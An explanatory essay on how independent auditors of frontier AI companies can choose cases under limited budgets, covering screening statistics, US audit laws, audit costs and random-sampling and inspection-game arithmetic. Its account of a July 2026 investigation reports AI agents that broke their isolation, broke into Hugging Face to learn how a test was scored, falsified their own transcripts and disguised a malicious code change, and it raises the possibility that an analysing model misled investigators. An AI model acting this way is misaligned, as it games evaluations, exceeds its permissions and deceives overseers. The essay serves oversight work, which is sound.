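# How to audit AI companies when not everything can be checked

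## What an audit of an AI company examines, and why it cannot cover everything

A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are American examples. In an audit of such a company, people independent of its management use non-public evidence to find out whether it does what it claims to do about safety and whether its safeguards work. Banks, manufacturers and listed companies already rely on independent testing of this sort, as the National Law Review points out.

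AI systems now do a large part of the work at AI companies, and they leave far more records than any auditor could read carefully, so auditors have to choose what to examine closely. One view is that they should choose at random. Another is that they should follow warning signs, such as an odd entry in the records or a tip from an employee. There is also a case for continuous coverage, in which machines check everything and outside assessors work inside the company for months.

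### The material and its volume

Much of the material consists of transcripts. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as running programs and editing files, and a transcript is the log of those steps, often with the model's written reasoning. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has tried to get around its restrictions would probably look here first. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at once on a single internal platform. If each agent left just one transcript a day and a reviewer could read one in ten minutes, reading them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each.

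Ten minutes is probably too little time to judge the record of a long task. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of AI's part in the company's own research, cites a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, or two working days.

Anthropic also reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its working software, in May 2026. Human review of that code has become the bottleneck inside the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The reviewers are presumably employees who know the software, while an outside auditor looking for the one change that switched off a monitor would have to search the same code with less knowledge of it. The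 volume of code is growing outside Anthropic too. GitHub, the platform where most of the world's software projects keep their code, received roughly one billion code changes in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026.

A company runs few enough large training runs that it could list them all, but it takes a long time to understand what data went into each one, what behaviour the company rewarded and how much computing power it used. The computing power also matters legally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state's governor signed in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so an auditor who checked only the original run could get the total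 wrong.

Companies also use their models internally, sometimes long before the public can. The Illinois Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from this internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Finally, people at the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to release it. The evidence for these safety decisions is a mixture of test results, meeting notes, messages and what the participants remember, so an auditor needs interviews as much as data.

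A single incident can fall into several of these categories and overwhelm its investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

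### Scalable oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei (who now heads Anthropic), Chris Olah and colleagues called the general problem "scalable oversight", meaning how to supervise a system well when the supervisor can judge only a small share of what it does.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would satisfy someone who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody has time to do that after every cleaning, so the owner uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. This check doesn't fully measure what the owner cares about, and a robot that learns from it may learn to hide the dirt.

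Amodei and colleagues turn this into a formal problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt and adjusts itself to score higher. In the modified version, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts, but the researchers still judge it by its reward on all of them. The paper distinguishes ways of choosing which attempts show a reward. They might be a random subset, or the system might request the reward wherever feedback would be most useful, which researchers call active learning.

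Auditing a company is a case of the same problem. The company's activity corresponds to the full set of attempts, a close examination corresponds to the reward that takes the supervisor much effort to give, and the public cares about how the company behaves in all its activity, including what no auditor examines. Auditors also have to choose between random and targeted checks, as the supervisor does with feedback. But in active learning the system under supervision helps to choose which attempts the supervisor judges, and an audit would be nearly useless if the company chose the cases. Unlike a cleaning robot, a company also contains people who know that the auditors are coming and who may have reasons to hide something from them.

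Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem* (2024) that experts could often work out whether a particular piece of AI work was sound if they had enough hours. They cannot spend those hours on every piece, so the practical question is how much good supervision a given amount of expert time can provide. He disagrees with the emphasis that others place on work humans cannot judge at all.

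METR's investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done in July, but they could not have done the same for every group of agents that OpenAI ran that month. Some questions may be impossible to settle however much time an auditor has, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. Most of what an auditor wants to know seems possible to settle with enough time, so the limit is the audit budget, which is the number of detailed audits, or hours of them, that someone can pay for in a given period.

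### Screening, flags and their error rates

A detailed audit is a close examination of one case by qualified people with access to non-public evidence. A case can be a transcript, a code change, a training run or a decision. The choice of what to treat as a case matters because a plan that many agents carry out together may leave hundreds of transcripts that each look harmless.

Since detailed audits are scarce, auditors may first use screening, a check that takes little effort and that they apply to many cases to decide which deserve a detailed audit. Screening might be a keyword search, or a second AI model that reads transcripts and gives each a suspicion score. Each case that screening picks out gets a flag. A flag is one kind of warning sign, which is any observation that makes it more likely that there is a problem. Tips and incident reports are also warning signs. A triggered audit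 is one that starts from a warning sign, and a random audit is a detailed audit of a case that the auditor has picked by chance, with a known probability.

Screening misses some real problems and wrongly flags some sound cases. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 cases, 20 of which contain a real problem.

| | Real problem | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
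| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four quantities describe what has happened here.

- The base rate is the share of all cases that really contain a problem: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of real problems that get a flag: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that get a flag by mistake: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to contain a real problem: 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

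People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table the false-positive rate is only 5%, yet three flags in four are false alarms, because there are so many more sound cases than bad ones for the screen to be wrong about. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound but flagged. If problems were ten times rarer, with a base rate of 0.2%, the same screen's precision would fall from about 25% to about 3%, and an auditor would open about 32 flagged cases for each real problem. Serious attempts by a model to escape its restrictions presumably occur in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

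False positives become a bigger problem as volume grows. A screen with a 5% false-positive rate, applied to 30,000 problem-free transcripts, produces 1,500 false flags. If those transcripts come from a single day, auditors could face another 1,500 false flags the next day. Screening reduces the number of cases that need a close look, but there may still be more than the budget allows.

In a real audit, nobody sees the whole table. An auditor who opens every flagged case learns the numbers in the top row, and therefore the precision. But the 4 missed problems are among the 935 unflagged cases, and until somebody opens some of those, the recall and the base rate are guesses.

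### Who must audit, and who may

The broadest commitment to auditing in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a non-binding, one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces its wording on four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems in them.

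The Accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The National Law Review notes that it also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what methods auditors should use and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law at some point. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a mid-October commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still described the Accord as voluntary and as a path toward self-regulation.

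Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire an independent third party for an audit every year from 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds no such requirement in the laws of California or New York. The company pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of this size.

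Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the Illinois audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls. The Act's text is a little narrower. It refers to the requirements of one section, which covers the company's published safety framework, its reports on new models, its summaries of internal risk and the honesty of its public statements. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, so an auditor can still examine those procedures.

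The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect trade secrets and dangerous information, the company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable, but they make each hour of reading more valuable, because the auditor has to finish the examination on site.

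California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring AI companies to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The law explicitly does not require developers to use one. A company might still choose to, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must meet standards of independence and may not retaliate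 against whistleblowers on their staff.

None of this settles which cases auditors should open. The Accord calls for checking whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Finding out whether a monitor catches what it should requires a close look at individual cases that it flagged or let through, and the Accord has no rule for picking them. Organisations applying to become verifiers in California must submit their proposed methods, so the state could in principle set expectations about selection before 2028. Illinois refers auditors to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and requires their reports to describe the method and the kind of information they reviewed. Readers may therefore learn how an auditor chose cases, but only afterwards. An auditor who starts work in Illinois in January 2028 with money for fifty detailed audits will have a right to the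 necessary evidence but no instructions on which fifty cases to open.

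## What a detailed audit costs

Fifty detailed audits could cost tens of thousands of dollars or many millions, depending on which cases the auditor examines. An engineer who knows the software might audit one code change in an afternoon, but auditing a large training run could take several specialists weeks. Their fees would be only part of the cost.

### Where the time and money go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits to draw on expertise in AI testing, safety, security and governance, and on specialists in subjects such as biological weapons when relevant. Few organisations have all this expertise, so a lead auditor would often hire subcontractors. Some tests also need expensive materials. One evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to test models on serious unpublished software flaws. Information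 about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Before anyone reads a transcript, the auditor and the company have to agree on the audit's scope, access and what the auditor may publish. The auditor then has to learn how the company's internal tools and records work. Most of this work is the same whether the auditor opens one case or fifty, so the first case takes by far the most work.

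Secrecy raises costs for both the company and the auditor. The company may have to supply monitored laptops or a secure reading room, like the "clean rooms" that companies negotiating a merger use to look at each other's confidential data. The auditor needs good security of its own, because holding the secrets of several competing AI companies makes it an obvious target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models (METR, 2026), and attackers later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it had to investigate both incidents with its security consultants.

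The company's staff also have to answer questions, retrieve data and check drafts for errors and trade secrets. The staff best able to do this often have the least time, especially just after an incident.

Finally, an audit can delay the work under review. If a company holds back a new model for three weeks while auditors examine it, the lost revenue could easily exceed the auditors' fees. If the company doesn't wait, the auditors may end up describing a system that has already changed. Some evaluators want testing to start during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment was no longer the important barrier for harm. Starting earlier would also give auditors more time before release.

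A simple model puts these costs together:

total cost = (cases screened × cost of screening one) + (cases audited × cost of auditing one) + burden on the company.

In the invented example of 1,000 cases, screening flagged 65 and caught 16 of the 20 real problems. If it costs $2 to screen a case and $5,000 to audit one, screening costs $2,000 and the 65 audits cost $325,000, for a total of about $20,000 per problem found. Auditing all 1,000 cases would find the other four problems too, but would cost $5 million, or $250,000 per problem. If each audit also took ten hours of company staff time at $150 an hour, that time would cost the company $97,500 with screening and $1.5 million without it.

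The model leaves out the high cost of the first case, and it treats the burden as a separate item even though the burden grows with every request for data. It is still useful for seeing who bears each cost. An auditor funded by donations bears the first two and the company bears the third, so the auditor has little financial reason to limit its requests, while the company has a reason to hand over as little as it can.

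### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level describes a whole engagement with a company, during which the auditor might examine many cases.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, selected internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
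| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of a model's internal workings, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews across the company | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, detailed logs, any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus training data, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

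At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But they could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a training run the company hadn't mentioned, or a safety procedure that exists only on paper. The authors acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't count this as an audit.

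AAL-2 auditors rely on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public is using. This should expose carelessness and show whether the company published only its favourable results. The auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled resemble the parts they didn't. Whether the second assumption holds depends heavily on how they chose the sample.

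At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope, and auditors should be able to detect most concealment, including large secret training runs. They still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. At AAL-4, auditors no longer assume that the company is cooperating. This level is meant for uses such as checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

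In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* rated AAL-1 as achievable immediately, AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year, AAL-3 as very difficult at best, and AAL-4 as infeasible. Much of the difficulty is technical. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to track the company's computing power closely enough to notice if any were unaccounted for, and nobody yet does this well. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can prove which programs it has run, and logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a method that lets a company and an auditor run a test together without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

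AAL-3 and AAL-4 also face organisational obstacles. Both need auditors with years of nearly unrestricted access, and AAL-4 would probably need a government's involvement. One estimate, offered as uncertain, is that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

The paper's prices are also estimates with "very high uncertainty," not a record of what anyone has paid. If they are roughly right, the Illinois law has a weakness. An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation, so a company that skipped its annual audit might lose nothing financially the first time. Cost alone is still a poor excuse, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers.

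### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what a close examination of a single incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, can involve. It describes both the findings and how the investigators worked. Many of the tasks in the agents' hacking test, ExploitGym, were accidentally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and used it to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on this message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test's scoring worked.

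On 29 July, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published on 26 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided $400,000 of free computing on its own GPT-5.6 Sol model.

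The investigators received a copy of the message board and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had shut off after the incident.

If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have missed most of what the agents did, including their successful attempts to falsify parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a sample of 15 messages about the attack and could find the agent that had written the message for only three of them, so it suspected that the transcripts left out most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated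 that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity.

Nobody could have read all of this material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. Even one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

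The investigators read many of the messages and selected passages from many transcripts. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the remaining work. They searched the full set of transcripts twelve times for particular kinds of behaviour, estimated when each action had happened and traced messages to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that had produced the message for 93 of 100 sampled messages.

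The investigators' AI agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators' agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

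The investigators could not check some other things. METR found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests, but acknowledged it might have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI assured the investigators that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for fixing the problem and how training had produced the behaviour. An investigation that also covered root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

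The burden on OpenAI is harder to measure. Its staff collected data several times, answered questions and sent back four rounds of comments or redactions. When METR proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, OpenAI initially declined because assembling it would have taken too long. OpenAI also allowed the public report to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. METR says it noted in the report anything important to its conclusions that OpenAI removed. It stands by its findings, but admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

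If the three investigators worked full time for the four weeks between the agreement and publication, they spent about 480 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, their labour would have cost $96,000, around a quarter of the value of the computing. Answering seven questions about one week of activity would then have cost roughly $500,000 in total, which is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit.

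Computing cost about $300 per transcript. Applying the same effort to 30,000 transcripts a day, the volume that Anthropic's internal platform might produce, would cost $9 million a day. Routine screening would presumably be much cheaper, since these transcripts were exceptionally long and METR went through them repeatedly. But the invented example assumed only $2 a case. At $300, screening those 1,000 cases would have cost almost as much as the 65 detailed audits.

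### How many audits the evaluators could carry out

Other engagements have been smaller. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research each spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours at Anthropic and 240 at OpenAI, not counting any time the companies' employees spent.

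METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for instance, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than its total contributions that year. Even so, METR clearly has far more money than it did two years ago.

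The number of people doing this work has grown more slowly. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and in October 2026 CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Large firms such as Accenture, which Anthropic is paying to place evaluators inside the company, could add many more people, though not all of them will know how to investigate a frontier model.

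If METR gave up everything else and assigned 30 people to investigations like the one at OpenAI, which took three people four weeks, it could complete about 115 in a year of 46 working weeks. At $400,000 each, the computing would cost $46 million, almost two-thirds of the $71 million, unless the companies under investigation continued to provide it free. METR refuses money from AI companies but relies on significant free use of their models, so a company could make an investigation harder by giving METR less free use. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting METR process ten times as much text per minute, which shows how much depends on the company's cooperation.

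Most auditors cannot fund their work through donations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues describe a rule of thumb from financial auditing that a client providing more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees may threaten the firm's independence. Under that rule, an auditor that charged one AI company $1 million would need total fees of roughly $7 million to $10 million a year. A continuous audit costing $3 million a year would require total fees of $20 million to $30 million. Because there are only a few frontier AI companies, a firm that audited nothing else could hardly meet this standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, or clients outside frontier AI.

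### What AI tools can make cheaper

AI tools have already cut the time needed for searching. METR's investigators said that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had, and reading everything would have taken decades. Tasks such as sorting messages, tracing their authors and repeating a company's tests should become cheaper as models improve and auditors reuse their software. Brundage and colleagues expect such savings, but add that auditors may spend the money on more computing as the consequences of missing a problem become more serious.

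Checking the results is harder to automate. A second AI model can review the first one's work, but when METR tried this with the misleading account of the malicious code change, the second model suggested that the first might have exaggerated how serious the behaviour was. An experienced person still has to decide what an agent was trying to do and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

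AI tools help even less with the work of dealing with the company. Somebody has to negotiate access, persuade busy employees to talk, and argue over redactions. Employees may also be nervous about talking. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed their account.

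An auditor may also have little choice about which AI tools to use. METR would have had less reason to worry about collusion if another developer's model had analysed the transcripts, but OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's model read them.

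## The case for choosing audits at random

The simplest way to choose fifty of 1,000 code changes for a detailed audit is to number them all and have a computer pick at random. Every change then has a 5% chance of a detailed audit, no matter who wrote it or how harmless it looks.

Random audits are useful mainly because nobody can predict which changes will be checked. An engineer who learned that auditors opened only changes to the monitoring software could hide a problem elsewhere, but a random draw has no pattern to exploit. The 5% chance also applies to every team, including those nobody has thought to suspect. And because the auditor knows each change's chance of selection, the fifty results can be used to estimate how common problems are among all 1,000 changes, which can't be done with triggered audits alone.

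When audits are chosen at random, being audited also doesn't imply that anyone is suspected of wrongdoing. If employees are used to random audits, one prompted by a colleague's tip looks like any other, which helps protect the colleague's identity.

Random audits require a complete list of cases. Auditors cannot select a change that the company leaves off the list, so they need to compare the list with other records and draw the sample themselves.

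### The chance of finding at least one failure

Suppose that a share *f* of cases contain a failure, and that a detailed audit recognises a failure with probability *s*. A single random audit finds a failure with probability *f*·*s* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *f*·*s*. The chance that *n* audits all find nothing is (1 − *f*·*s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

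1 − (1 − *f*·*s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a base rate of 2% and auditors who recognise every problem, fifty random audits would find at least one problem about 64% of the time. If the auditors recognised only half of the problems, that would fall to about 40%. If the auditors can't recognise a certain kind of problem, *s* is zero for that kind and no number of audits will find it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply this reasoning to a new kind of audit in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that people at AI companies are approving AI-written work they don't understand. A comprehension audit therefore tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research can explain it.

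The auditors work inside the company for a long period. They pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, like the oral defence of a thesis. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them has to explain the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its decisions. They don't have to explain the model's behaviour better than anyone else in the industry could.

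If the auditors find a serious gap in understanding, the company has to hold back any release that depends on the work until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

Auditors would have a lot of freedom in choosing contributions, but Bodkin and colleagues want them to choose some at random, or at random within each part of the organisation. After studying a contribution, auditors may decide that it doesn't need a meeting, but they must hold one if they drew the contribution at random. Without this exception, the auditors' judgement about what looks safe would influence the random sample.

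The first three rows of the table give their figures for the number of random audits needed. The last two rows extend the calculation to rarer failures.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The failure rate here is the share of audits that would end in a failing grade, so it already includes *s*. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits per quarter are almost certain to find at least one failure. At the earlier assumption of $5,000 per audit, 17 audits cost $85,000, while the 4,603 needed at a failure rate of 0.1% cost about $23 million.

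Bodkin and colleagues say their calculation assumes that failures are independent of each other. This assumption isn't needed when auditors draw contributions one by one from the full list, because the chance of finding a failure then depends only on how many there are, even if a single careless team produced them all. It does matter when auditors draw a few teams and examine several contributions from each, because they may miss the careless team altogether.

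Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier AI company, so the failure rate is unknown. The paper's evidence comes from open-source AI projects, where human reviewers now write fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate for changes made with detectable AI help had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level, and the rate for other changes to 46%. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention, but they may still understand most of what they approve.

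Even if fifty random audits find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Plant inspectors face the same limit. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) warns that sampling can never prove that a shipment is free of a pest. It can only show, with a stated confidence, that infestation is below a stated level. That confidence is commonly 99% for plants meant for growing and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

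### Drawing from a short list

The formula above assumes far more cases than audits, so it gives wrong answers for a short list. For a 95% chance of finding a single bad case among 1,000, it gives 2,995 audits, about three times the number of cases.

Nuclear inspectors, who check that containers still hold the material that a plant's operator has declared, use a rule for short lists. If an inspector checks *n* of *N* items, a bad item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* bad items escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for *n* gives

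*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*d*</sup>).

Finding at least one of 20 bad items among 1,000 takes about 139 checks, if we accept a 5% risk of missing them all. If only one item is bad, it takes 950. The rule is a close approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, found that the exact calculation never requires more checks than the agency's formula and saves at most three.

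The IAEA calculates *d* as the number of items a cheating operator would need to tamper with to collect a significant quantity of nuclear material, then chooses a sample large enough to find at least one of them. An auditor of an AI company can reason the same way about harms that build up over many cases, such as those from routinely skipping safety reviews. But a single code change that disables a monitor might do serious damage. Then *d* is 1, and the auditor has to check nearly everything.

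### Estimating how common problems are

If an auditor opens 100 cases at random and finds problems in two, the natural estimate of the base rate is 2%. This estimate could be well off, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. But it is unbiased, meaning that estimates from many repeated draws would average out to the true rate. If audits recognise only a share *s* of problems, the auditor also has to divide the estimate by *s*, which somebody has to measure separately, perhaps by planting known problems.

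Cases don't need equal chances of selection, as long as the auditor knows what the chances were. Each problem then counts as one divided by its chance of selection. In the earlier invented example, screening flagged 65 of 1,000 cases, including 16 of the 20 real problems. Suppose the auditor opens all 65 and a random 187 of the 935 unflagged cases, or one in five. A problem among the flagged cases counts once, and a problem among the unflagged cases counts five times, because it also represents four cases that nobody opened.

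If the auditor finds one problem among the 187, the estimate is 16 + 5 = 21 problems in total and a screening recall of 76%, compared with the true figures of 20 and 80%. The auditor also has a 41% chance of finding none of the four missed problems and wrongly concluding that screening caught everything. Over all possible draws, the estimated total still averages exactly 20. The 187 extra audits would cost $935,000, nearly three times as much as auditing the flagged cases. That is a lot to pay for a rough estimate, but without them the auditor couldn't tell whether screening had missed four problems or four hundred.

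Much smaller samples can answer cruder questions. METR's Hugging Face investigators, for instance, could trace only three of their 15 sampled messages to OpenAI's first transcripts. If those transcripts had covered half of the activity, there would have been less than a 2% chance of finding three or fewer matches in a random sample of 15. Some messages may have failed to match for other reasons, but the sample was enough to show that the investigators should ask for more transcripts.

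Random audits are also the best way to follow a trend. If audits triggered by a risk factor find twice as many problems at a company as they did last year, problems may have become more common or the screening may have improved. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to report the results of random audits separately from those of triggered audits.

### The inspection game

A company that expects audits may change its behaviour, and the auditor may respond to the change. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the theory to work on arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental protection. A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) includes game-theoretic results alongside its instructions on sample sizes, which is useful when the inspected party can choose where to cheat.

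Suppose that a breach, such as skipping a required safety test, is worth *g* to the company if nobody finds it. If an audit finds it, the company loses that gain and pays a penalty *P*. When the chance of an audit is *p* and audits always recognise the breach, the company can expect to make

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pP*.

A breach has no expected gain once the chance of an audit, *p*, reaches *g*/(*g* + *P*). With a gain *g* of $1 million and a penalty *P* of $9 million, a 10% chance is enough, so the auditor can leave 90% of cases unaudited.

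In the classical economic theory of deterrence, a government can make up for fewer audits with larger penalties, because potential rule-breakers care only about the audit rate multiplied by the penalty. Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci (2021) consider this incomplete. They argue that a larger penalty is clearly bad for a taxpayer, but a higher audit rate may not be, because the situation can also contain a hidden reward.

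For the auditor, an audit costs *c*, and catching a breach is worth *B* to the auditor or the public. If a share *q* of cases contain a breach, a random audit is worth *qB* on average, so auditing makes sense only when *q* is at least *c*/*B*. If breaches are rarer than that, the auditor saves money by stopping audits, and breaches then become profitable. If they are more common, the auditor will want to audit every case, and the company will stop committing them. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a breach rate of *c*/*B* and an audit chance of *g*/(*g* + *P*).

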